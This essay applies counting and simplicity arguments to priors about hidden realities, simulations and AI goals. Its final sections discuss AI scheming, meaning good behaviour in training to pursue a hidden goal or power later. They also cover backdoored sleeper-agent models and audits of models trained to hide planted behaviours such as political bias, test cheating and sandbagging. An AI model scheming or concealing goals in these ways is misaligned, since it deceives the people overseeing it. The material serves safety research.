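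Some networks lack the usual bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions a 2025 design whose specialised units favour complex functions instead. It also describes a 2026 study of Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, which found their simplicity bias so extreme that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets. One task in that study was parity, which asks whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. A short program can compute parity, but networks trained by gradient descent have difficulty learning it because knowing only some of those bits doesn't help predict the answer.

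### Where do the random inputs come from?

In all of these experiments except the World Bank series, the researchers supplied the random inputs. The way they drew those inputs can affect the results as much as the map does. The same ten-layer network either distributed probability evenly across levels of complexity or strongly favoured complex functions, depending only on the spread of its random parameters. Changing this spread had little effect on networks built from another common type of unit.

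Random inputs sometimes occur in nature. Mutations alter genetic sequences roughly at random, so a bias in how sequences produce shapes can affect which shapes are available for natural selection. Alaskandarani and Dingle think simplicity bias can help explain why so many biological forms are symmetrical, because this explanation requires only an overall tendency towards simple forms.

Such a process is much harder to identify for hypotheses about the world in general. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that natural settings lack universal machines and purely random programs. Even a universal machine may not be running random programs. Alaskandarani and Dingle give the example of a desktop computer that folds random RNA sequences. The computer could run any program, but its outputs have the biases of RNA folding, so the digits of π do not appear with high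 probability.

The World Bank series come closest to a test on the world, because no experimenter sampled the inputs that produced them. Simple patterns were more common there too. But the series show how often certain patterns occur in economic and social data, not how often simple theories are true, and many of the series are simple because populations and economies tend to grow steadily. We also know about this growth from observation, whereas the counting argument was supposed to give a prior before any observation. Sampling hypotheses about the universe would require a population of universes or a process that selects theories at random. Hutter postulates such a population by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program, and no experiment with RNA or neural networks can test that assumption.

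A simple output does not suggest that a simple input produced it. Fewer than 1 in 512 of all binary inputs of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so if a tenth of the inputs produce some simple output, at most 2 per cent of that tenth can be shortened that much. Likewise, a randomly drawn network that computes a simple function has thousands of parameters with no pattern.

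## Does the argument tell against a hidden reality behind what we observe?

No experiment can draw universes at random, but we can still count them if we assume that every possible universe exists. Malcolm (2000), in *WR/Induction failure problem*, uses this assumption to answer the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie had rejected it because it seems to imply that known physical laws should soon fail, since there appear to be far more ways for a universe to become lawless than to carry on as before.

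Malcolm supposes, loosely following Kant, that some unobserved reality lies behind our experience, and asks what sort of reality it probably is. One could specify our world by listing perceptions or the positions of objects, or by stating physical laws and starting conditions and deriving everything else from them. Malcolm expects law-governed realities to be the most common because their specifications are the shortest.

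This version of the argument favours a hidden reality. We don't experience physical laws or distant particles directly, but assuming they exist makes our experiences much shorter to describe. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly in 1912, in a passage quoted in *The emergence of the physical world from information processing* (2010). He called the idea that life is a dream "a less simple hypothesis" than the idea that independent objects cause our sensations.

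### Malcolm's count

Suppose that it takes n symbols to specify our universe. A universe just like ours except that a cow suddenly explodes takes n + d symbols, where the extra d symbols describe the explosion. Among all strings of some greater length over an alphabet of k symbols, those that begin with our universe's specification have d more free symbols than those that begin with the other universe's, so there are k^d times as many. With a binary alphabet and d = 30, the ratio is about a billion to one.

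Hutter and Standish use the same kind of count, but in Malcolm's version the free symbols specify other entities or universes instead of being left unread. The position of the specification matters because, if it could appear anywhere in the string, nearly every sufficiently long string would contain specifications of both universes, and one would have to count how often each occurs.

Malcolm applies the same ratio to a universe identical to ours that has a needlessly long specification, and concludes that we almost certainly live in a universe with the shortest specification. The count does not support this, because there may be up to a billion specifications with 30 unnecessary bits, and together they could be as common as the shortest. Moreover, all but n symbols in every string specify something other than our universe. So almost every string contains some hidden addition, even though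 any particular addition is rare.

### One symbol for a universe

Mallah (1999), in *Re: Flying rabbits and dragons*, objected to an earlier version of this argument, which allowed infinitely many symbols. In that version, our laws took n axioms and a universe with dragons took 2n. Mallah accepted that the count works with only a few symbols. With a very large set of symbols, however, choosing one can take more information than describing a whole universe, and a single symbol can stand for either universe.

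Both specifications then have length one, so neither leaves more free space than the other. Mallah anticipated the reply that more symbols would stand for the simpler universe, and pointed out that it assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

Malcolm's later version is still vulnerable because it counts axioms, despite naming the symbol as the usual basic unit. An axiom can have any length, so there are infinitely many, and the ratio k^d has no definite value. Joining two axioms with "and" also turns them into one. Malcolm could solve both problems by spelling everything out in a finite alphabet, as the counting argument requires anyway.

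The rules of interpretation are still an issue. Mallah noted that each Turing machine interprets the same symbols differently, so an average over all machines needs a natural way to weight them, which he suspected exists. Müller later proved that his own random walk gives no universal machine a lasting share. This counts against Mallah's suspicion, but it rules out only one method of weighting.

### How improbable can an imagined world be?

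Gabriel Wu argues in *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* that however complicated a hidden reality is, there is a limit to how improbable it can be if someone has actually thought of it. His example is a three-eyed goddess called Beatriz, who sends each dead person to a field where the number of dandelions depends on how many Cheetos they ate.

Suppose the shortest program for the ordinary scientific view of the universe is n bits long. Another program can compute that universe's whole history, find the person thinking of Beatriz, read the scenario from that person's brain, and print it. This second program therefore needs only n bits plus a pointer to the thinker. Wu estimates the pointer's length as follows.

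| What the pointer selects | Number of possibilities | Bits needed | Wu's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second since the universe began | 4 × 10^17 | 59 | 60 |
| A star | 10^24 | 80 | 80 |
| A human being | 10^10 | 34 | 35 |

The estimates add up to 175 bits, which Wu rounds up to 200. Describing the scenario takes no more than 200 bits, even if Beatriz's favourite number is one that someone typed by hitting keys for an hour.

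The arithmetic is right, but the program needs more than the pointer. It also has to recognise stars and people in the computed history, put them in order, and turn a pattern of brain activity into a complete description of a universe. The 25 bits left over from rounding can encode only about three characters of text, which is far too little for this. If the ordinary view covers every branch of a quantum universe, the pointer must also select the thinker's branch, which could take vastly more bits.

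If these extra instructions take a million bits, the limit is about a million bits instead of 200. That limit is still the same for every scenario, however elaborate, so Wu's main idea holds. His case is also stronger because someone who imagines Beatriz leaves most details open, and a vague scenario is at least as probable as any complete universe that fits it.

Wu then turns the 200 bits into a probability. He gives all universes of complexity n a combined prior of 2^(−n) and divides it equally among up to 2^n of them, so each gets 2^(−2n). Both the ordinary view and the Beatriz scenario fit everything we observe, so the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. The scenario is therefore at least 2^(−400) times as probable as the ordinary view, or about 4 × 10^(−121).

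This prior divides a universe's probability by four for each extra bit. The universal prior divides it by two, which raises the lower limit to 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61), up to a constant factor. Wu says that most reasonable priors would lead to similar conclusions. The lower limit does stay positive under both priors, but it is about 10^60 times smaller under his. He doubts that such tiny probabilities should affect anyone's everyday decisions.

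### Worlds that change later

Some hidden realities differ from the ordinary view only in what happens in the future. Malcolm considers a universe identical to ours until its laws suddenly change, and argues that it is rarer than ours because it needs more axioms. But this compares our universe with only one such alternative. The change could happen at any later time, so all the possibilities have to be added together.

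Suppose a program for such a world consists of our world's program, s bits of instructions for making a switch, the time t of the switch, and a program for what happens afterwards. Relative to our world's program, its weight is

2^(−(s + bits for t + bits for what follows)).

If t and the later program mark their own ends, then by Kraft's inequality the sum over all times and all sequels is at most 2^(−s).

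We have also observed that the laws have not changed yet, which rules out changes at earlier times. How much this rules out depends on how the program encodes t. One reasonable code gives all times with b binary digits a combined share of 1/(b(b + 1)) and divides it equally among them. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, and that number has 59 binary digits.

| When the laws change | Combined share of these times |
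|---|---|
| In one particular second about now | about 1 in 10^21 |
| Within the next day | about 1 in 10^16 |
| Within the next 4.5 billion years | about 1 in 7,000 |
| At any time after that | 1 in 60 |

A change in a given second takes about 70 bits to specify, but a change at *some* time in the distant future takes only about 6. If the switching instructions take 20 bits, all changes after the next 4.5 billion years together have at most one 63-millionth of the weight of the unchanging world. For changes within the next day, the figure is about one in 10^22. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect the laws to hold tomorrow. Its case against their ever changing depends almost entirely on the length of the switching instructions, which varies with the description language.

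Waiting longer reduces the last share in the table only slowly, in proportion to the number of digits in the universe's age. Under the universal prior it falls even more slowly, because some enormous times, such as 10^100 seconds, have very short descriptions. These figures assume that no changing world has a shorter program of some other kind.

In *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999), Malcolm describes his earlier worry that universes with "flying rabbits" would dominate, because rabbits could appear at endlessly many places along an infinite string, even though each is extremely improbable. He came to think that this would not happen if there were only finitely many kinds of visible rabbit. The limit of 2^(−s) holds even without that condition. A program that reads random text forever and releases a rabbit whenever a certain pattern appears is sure to release one eventually, but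 it still needs extra instructions to check for the pattern.

### Does a simulation need a longer description?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if most human lives take place in computer simulations, ours probably do too. The obvious objection is that a simulation needs an outer world and a computer as well as the world we observe.

Treating our world as a simulation inside an outer world can make the description longer or shorter, and nobody knows the actual lengths. Suppose the shortest program that generates our world directly has 1,000 bits. If the outer world takes 800 bits and finding our simulation in it takes another 300, the direct program is 100 bits shorter and has 2^100 times the weight. But if the outer world takes 600 bits and finding the simulation takes 200, the simulation gives the shorter description. The same reasoning that led Malcolm from perceptions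 to physical laws would then lead from those laws to an outer world.

An outer world can be very simple if it contains everything, but this does not shorten the description of our own world. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses and criticises the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that a whole collection is often simpler than one of its members. For example, a few equations specify every possible universe filled with a perfect fluid, whereas a typical one of those universes requires a vast amount of starting data. Similarly, a short program can run all other programs, including one for our world, but specifying which one is ours takes roughly as many bits as our world's own program contains.

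In the case Bostrom had in mind, the simulators belong to our own future or to a civilisation like ours. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that real and simulated minds then share one physical universe, so the same program describes its laws for both. They differ only in the length of the program that locates a mind in that universe and extracts it from the physical data, which may depend on whether the mind runs on a brain or a processor.

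The odds of being simulated are then the ratio of simulated to real minds, multiplied by the ratio of the average weights of their extraction programs. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated minds for every real one. If extracting a simulated mind takes 20 bits more than extracting a real one, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against being simulated. If it takes 20 bits less, they are about a billion to one in favour. Leuenberger does not estimate this difference, but he rejects another writer's claim that the simulation hypothesis has a probability of 2^(−99,000), which is based on the complexity of the agent who built the simulation. On his account, the agent needs no separate description because the same physical laws produce it.

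*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) argues that simulations should greatly outnumber real worlds, because illusions take less computation than real things. Most people, for example, have seen nuclear explosions only on film. But a computation with fewer steps can require a longer program. A simulation that calculates only what its inhabitants look at saves an enormous number of steps, yet it needs additional rules to decide what to calculate and to keep the results consistent. Those rules lengthen the program, which lowers its weight under the universal prior, and the saved steps do nothing to raise it. A prior that penalised running time might favour such simulations, but counting strings by length gives no reason to adopt one.

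*The emergence of the physical world from information processing* also claims that simplicity now favours virtual reality. It suggests that a limit on processing explains the speed of light more simply than empty space does, and that starting up a virtual world is simpler than a real universe arising from nothing. Neither comparison includes a description of the processor or of whatever started it.

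Adding up all possible simulations also leaves the question open. By the coding theorem, the total weight of all programs for our world is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. If the shortest is a direct program, simulations could still be more probable in total than direct programs unless that constant is below 2, and nobody has shown that it is.

### Rejecting hidden worlds without counting

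The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, is moderately confident that he is not simulated, but he doesn't base this on a count of possible worlds. He considers worlds that match ours until today and turn into plum jam tomorrow. "On any way of counting possibilities", he writes, there are at least as many of these worlds as worlds where the usual patterns continue. He thinks rationality nevertheless requires us to give the jam worlds a negligible prior probability.

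Schwarz is right about the number of worlds. For every world that continues as usual, there is another that is the same until tomorrow and then turns into jam. Counting *programs* of equal length instead favors the usual world, because a program for the jam world needs extra instructions, which leave less room for filler, so fewer programs produce it. Schwarz could reply that programs that differ only in their filler describe the same possibility and shouldn't be counted separately. To reject the jam world, one must therefore assume either that programs are the right things to count or, like Schwarz, that some possibilities deserve less credence from the start.

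Schwarz extends this argument to simulations. If our experiences of tables and trees are deceptive, a simulation is like a hallucination and deserves the same low prior. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that simulated trees could be real trees, so our beliefs about them might be true. Schwarz answers that this would still leave an unobserved outer world, which he compares to a café full of ectoplasmic angels that never interact with ordinary matter. The comparison is not quite fair, because the outer world produces what we observe and might shorten the description of what we observe, whereas adding the angels can only lengthen it.

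Schwarz also thinks that Bostrom's argument undermines itself. It relies on scientific findings about brains and computers, but if we are simulated, we have less reason to trust those findings as a guide to the world outside the simulation. He therefore rejects the assumption that we are equally likely to be any of the beings who share our experiences. He admits that his argument begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, but he doesn't think one should argue with sceptics on their own terms.

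Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, also rejects that assumption, but he doesn't say that the simulation is improbable. His theory has no external world at the most basic level. He starts from the information that makes up an observer at a given moment and postulates that universal induction gives the probabilities of what the observer becomes next. In the simplest version, the observer is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, with probabilities taken from a variant of the universal prior.

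Müller proves that if some computable process has complexity K, the observer's experiences have a probability of at least 2^(−K) of coming to follow that process ever more closely. Observers can therefore expect to find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws. He notes, there and in an updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), that the observer's place in that world must also be simple to specify.

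On this view, the number of simulated copies of an observer does not affect what the observer should expect. Müller compares two predictions. In one, life goes on as usual. In the other, the Moon is replaced by the face of a creature that claims to have created the simulation. Induction favours the first, so the observer should expect it even if most copies are in simulations. If a simulation runs without outside interference, Müller considers it meaningless to ask whether the observer is "really" in it or in an unsimulated world with the same laws. He also holds that turning off such a simulation would not end the observer's experiences.

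The question has an answer only when the outside world affects the simulation. Müller imagines an operator who puts a giant pink rabbit next to a simulated woman's house. The figure on the screen will look surprised, but according to Müller's theory, the woman herself will probably go on experiencing her world without the rabbit.

Müller derives these conclusions by assuming, as a law of nature, that induction is reliable, not by counting possible worlds. His theory therefore cannot explain why induction is reliable. He accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine. His theorem about simple worlds meets this condition because it concerns the long run, but it does not give the probability that the Moon will vanish in the next few seconds.

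## Does the argument tell whether a well-behaved AI has a hidden goal?

An AI system is *scheming* if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. During training, it could give exactly the same answers as a system that has the goal its developers intended. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a narrower definition, in which the system behaves well to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He considers an AI that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has learned from varied real-world tasks by the usual training methods. He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that such an AI is scheming.

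### Two reasons to expect a hidden goal

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in each training task. The AI may earn the full reward because it values the coins, the reward itself, or something that always came with the coins. These are all fairly specific goals. But an AI that wants to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all time might also collect the coins, if it expected good results to stop the developers from changing its goal. According to what Carlsmith calls the counting argument, many more goals produce good training results through this kind of scheming than in any other way, so training will probably produce a schemer.

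The second argument is that, among so many goals, some may be shorter to specify than the intended one, and training may favour short specifications. Simplicity would then favour a hidden goal, though it usually counts against hidden structure. Adding a hidden weather simulation or a later change in the laws of nature makes a program longer, and so would adding a hidden goal to an AI that also had the intended one. But a schemer doesn't need the intended goal, because it works out that good behaviour serves the goal it already has, much as our perceptions follow from laws in Malcolm's universe and don't have to be listed.

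Suppose two programs are identical except for the part that states the goal. If the intended goal takes 60 bits to state and a hidden goal takes 20, the program with the hidden goal has 2^40, or about a trillion, times the weight of the other under the universal prior. But it may also need instructions for working out when to behave well and when to stop. If these take 70 bits, the program with the intended goal has about a billion times the weight of the other. Good behaviour in training doesn't change the odds, because both programs would produce it. The answer depends on a few description lengths that nobody has measured in a real AI system.

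### How large is the effect?

Carlsmith is wary of the counting argument because it treats training as a uniform draw from all the models that would earn a high reward. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. Even if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know his taste might divide the probability equally among cuisines instead of restaurants. The same choice arises in setting a prior, which can assign equal probability to each length or to each string.

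Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it. He admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

He also shows how quickly training could overcome a large excess of scheming goals. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for each non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps are then enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps reduce the ratio only if they remove schemers more often than other models, which they wouldn't do if both kinds of model earned the same reward and training treated them alike in every other respect.

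Carlsmith sees a reason why training might disfavour schemers, AIs that behave well to serve a hidden goal. A schemer has to reason about its long-term goal, the value of good behaviour and the chances of escape, and this extra reasoning may lower its performance. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage of a goal with a shorter description.

Carlsmith estimates that advantage in two ways. He first supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average. A goal that took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

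Even this estimate is probably far too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to behave well. The two kinds of model may differ only in which concept they use as a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, each with its own 50-bit label. If a label takes one parameter per bit, choosing a concept with a shorter label saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

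Whether 50 is a small number depends on how training favours simplicity. If a short goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. If training instead resembled a draw from the universal prior, a 50-bit difference would favour the shorter program by about 10^15 to 1, however long the rest of the program was.

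A strong preference for short goals would also imply that an AI that had learned only to collect gold coins should end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that happened to be the shortest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this. He thinks scheming goals can probably be simpler than the alternatives, but he gives the point little independent weight in his 25 per cent estimate.

### A count that predicts the wrong result

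In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right, so counting functions implies that trained networks should nearly always overfit.

One example is a network that learned to add numbers from 0 to 9,999 after training on 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all 992 training examples. A function drawn uniformly from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new sum right, but the network learned to answer new sums. Wider networks usually do better, although by this reasoning they should do worse, because they can represent more of the functions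 that fit the training examples but get new sums wrong.

Belrose and Pope also show that networks can represent the bad functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, started with many such networks nearby, still found a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

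Belrose and Pope blame both failures on the indifference principle. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities, and any event has a probability of one half if we divide them only into the event happening and not happening. Huemer suggests applying the principle only to whatever explains everything else. This could justify counting goals but not functions, if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that directed the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's goals are only a convenient description of its behaviour, and that training a whole network for a task usually works better than building one from reusable parts. They put the probability that scheming will arise by itself at 0.1 per cent or less.

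In a reply below the essay, Carlsmith defends the idea of explicit goals by arguing that a goal can be a real explanation of behavior, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He also extends the story about Bob by supposing that the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that we learn Bob played golf last week. We would then know that the count was a poor guide to his leisure, but we would have learned little about where he eats. Carlsmith also thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained these networks.

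Models' failure to overfit shows that training is more likely to produce some kinds of function than others. This isn't evidence that training is less likely to produce schemers, because a schemer waiting for an opportunity also answers new test questions correctly. If training tends to produce simple functions, the argument about short goals applies again.

Belrose and Pope point out that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith thinks this more direct kind of evidence is more useful than debating the principle of indifference, and says it could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

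### Functions, programs and parameters

In a reply to Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger argued that they count functions when they should weigh programs. Counting functions gives the rule for addition the same weight as any irregular table of answers.

In the addition example, suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a weight of 2^(−1,000). Storing the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, at about 14.3 bits each. All the programs that begin with this stored list have a combined weight of at most 2^(−14,200), however many ways they answer the other sums. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will generalise, which agrees with the result.

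In another of their parallels, Belrose and Pope suggest that an overfitted network could be very simple, because it could give one constant answer outside the training set. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to something else does not seem simple. By the same calculation, if the experimenters chose their 992 pairs at random, a program needs about 17,900 bits just to identify the pairs for which it should add.

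Hubinger then applies the method to scheming. In his simplified model, all AIs have the same world model and search procedure, and differ only in their goals. The shortest acceptable goal takes *a* bits. A schemer needs *l* bits to make it pursue some long-term goal, and *b* more bits to determine which one. Hubinger considers the case where *l* is less than *a* but *l* + *b* is greater than *a*.

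If *a* = 40, *l* = 30 and *b* = 20, each particular scheming goal takes 50 bits, so the acceptable goal is 2^10 times as probable as any one of them. But there are 2^20 scheming goals, with a total weight of 2^(−30), which is 2^10 times the weight of the acceptable goal. The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming, even though every scheming goal is longer than the acceptable one. The proof of the excess-length theorem failed to limit this same quantity, the total weight of many longer programs.

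This example assumes that nearly every way of filling in the last 20 bits gives a goal that leads to scheming. If only one in 1,024 did, the two sides would be equally probable. Hubinger accepts that one could dispute the assumption that *l* is less than *a*, but he guesses that even a complete scheming goal is probably shorter than an acceptable one.

Counting and simplicity can be seen as two versions of one argument. The instruction "pursue some long-term goal" is short because it leaves so much open, and many programs satisfy it for the same reason. By the coding theorem, if very many programs produce the same behaviour, a relatively short program must produce it too, but that program need not be a schemer or have any goal. Carlsmith also warns against confusing a class of goals that is easy to specify with a goal that is itself simple.

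In the discussion, one of the two essayists objected that what holds for Turing machines need not hold for neural networks, and that weighting programs by length already builds in a strong assumption. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from drawing bits uniformly at random. Both are right about the weights, because they do follow from that draw, but the draw itself still needs to be justified. Hubinger agrees that real networks do not follow a pure simplicity prior, but considers it a reasonable first approximation because they generally don't overfit.

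Counting parameter settings would be closer to how networks work. Mingard and colleagues found that random settings favour simple functions in some networks, but those networks computed Boolean functions or classified images. None of them could have schemed, so the measurements do not show how many settings produce honest systems compared with scheming ones.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

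Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing what a system would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine its goal. They consider a machine that tries to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a *reward*, which scores each action in each situation, together with a *planner*, which turns any reward into a choice of actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, which they call the *policy*.

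For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Consider a robot that lifts light boxes and calls for help with heavy ones. At least five explanations fit everything it will ever do:

| Reward | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 for lifting a light box, −1 for lifting a heavy box, 0 for calling | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for lifting a light box, 1 for lifting a heavy box, 0 for calling | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
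| 0 for every action | Ignores the reward, lifts light boxes and calls for help with heavy ones |
| 1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the lowest reward |

Under the first explanation, the robot values useful work and avoids lifting heavy boxes. Under the second, it has the opposite values and always chooses the worst action by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three kinds of explanation degenerate, because they only restate the behaviour as a planner or a reward.

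Simplicity doesn't eliminate the strange explanations. Suppose the shortest description of a policy takes 1,000 bits, and converting between a policy and a pair of planner and reward takes 20 bits in either direction. Any pair that produces the policy must take at least 980 bits, since otherwise the pair and the conversion would describe the policy in fewer than 1,000. The degenerate pair that ignores the reward takes at most 1,020 bits, because the policy and one conversion are enough to describe it, so it is within 40 bits of the shortest possible pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so the true pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.

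The proof requires a language in which these conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that some languages have a one-symbol name for the true pair, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. A gap of 40 bits would also mean odds of about a trillion to one under the universal prior. The result shows that we can't rely on simplicity to find the true goal, but it doesn't show that simplicity always favours a degenerate one.

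They go further and conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone.

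The theorem also applies to AI systems, but its uncertainty is not the one about scheming. Someone who knew an AI's whole policy could attribute different goals to it and still know whether it would ever turn on its developers. Developers see only its behaviour so far, which may fit policies that differ later, but they can also examine its parameters, which the observer in the theorem cannot.

### Looking for the hidden objective

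Hubinger said in the same discussion that he had turned to experiments. In work published in 2024, he and his colleagues trained language models to behave differently when given a certain cue, and found that the hidden behaviour survived later safety training in large models but not in small ones. A critic in the discussion pointed out that the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the result is little evidence about whether it would arise by itself.

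More recent experiments test whether an investigator can find what someone else has hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

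The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. It questioned the model at length and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
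| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the investigator's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best methods, a second AI wrote the many different inputs. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from documents but had the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The investigator succeeded with these in 22.2 per cent of runs across all tools, and no tool improved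 on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Inspecting the models' internals did make a large difference in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that splits internal activity into recognisable features, and in 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words. But it succeeded in 15 runs without looking inside the models, by supplying the opening words of their replies. In other cases, the tool showed the right evidence but the investigator misread it. For example, it saw features about programming competitions but did not guess that a model was cheating on test cases.

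Two studies from 2025 also had mixed results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor tried to discover a model's secret. Asking directly and supplying the first words of the answer worked very well in two of three settings, including one in which the secret was the user's gender. In the third, called Taboo, almost nothing worked. Sheshadri and colleagues also report an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

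All these researchers could measure success because they knew what they had hidden. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Many of their 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a schemer might show no sign of its goal until it saw an opportunity. And because every model had something to find, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

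How much a clean audit should lower the probability of scheming depends on these rates as well as on the prior. Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm and detects scheming 58 per cent of the time, the best overall rate in the table. A clean result would then lower Carlsmith's estimate from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent, and Belrose and Pope's from 0.1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest models, Carlsmith's estimate would fall only to about 21 per cent. If a schemer could pass the audit every time, a clean result would leave both estimates unchanged.
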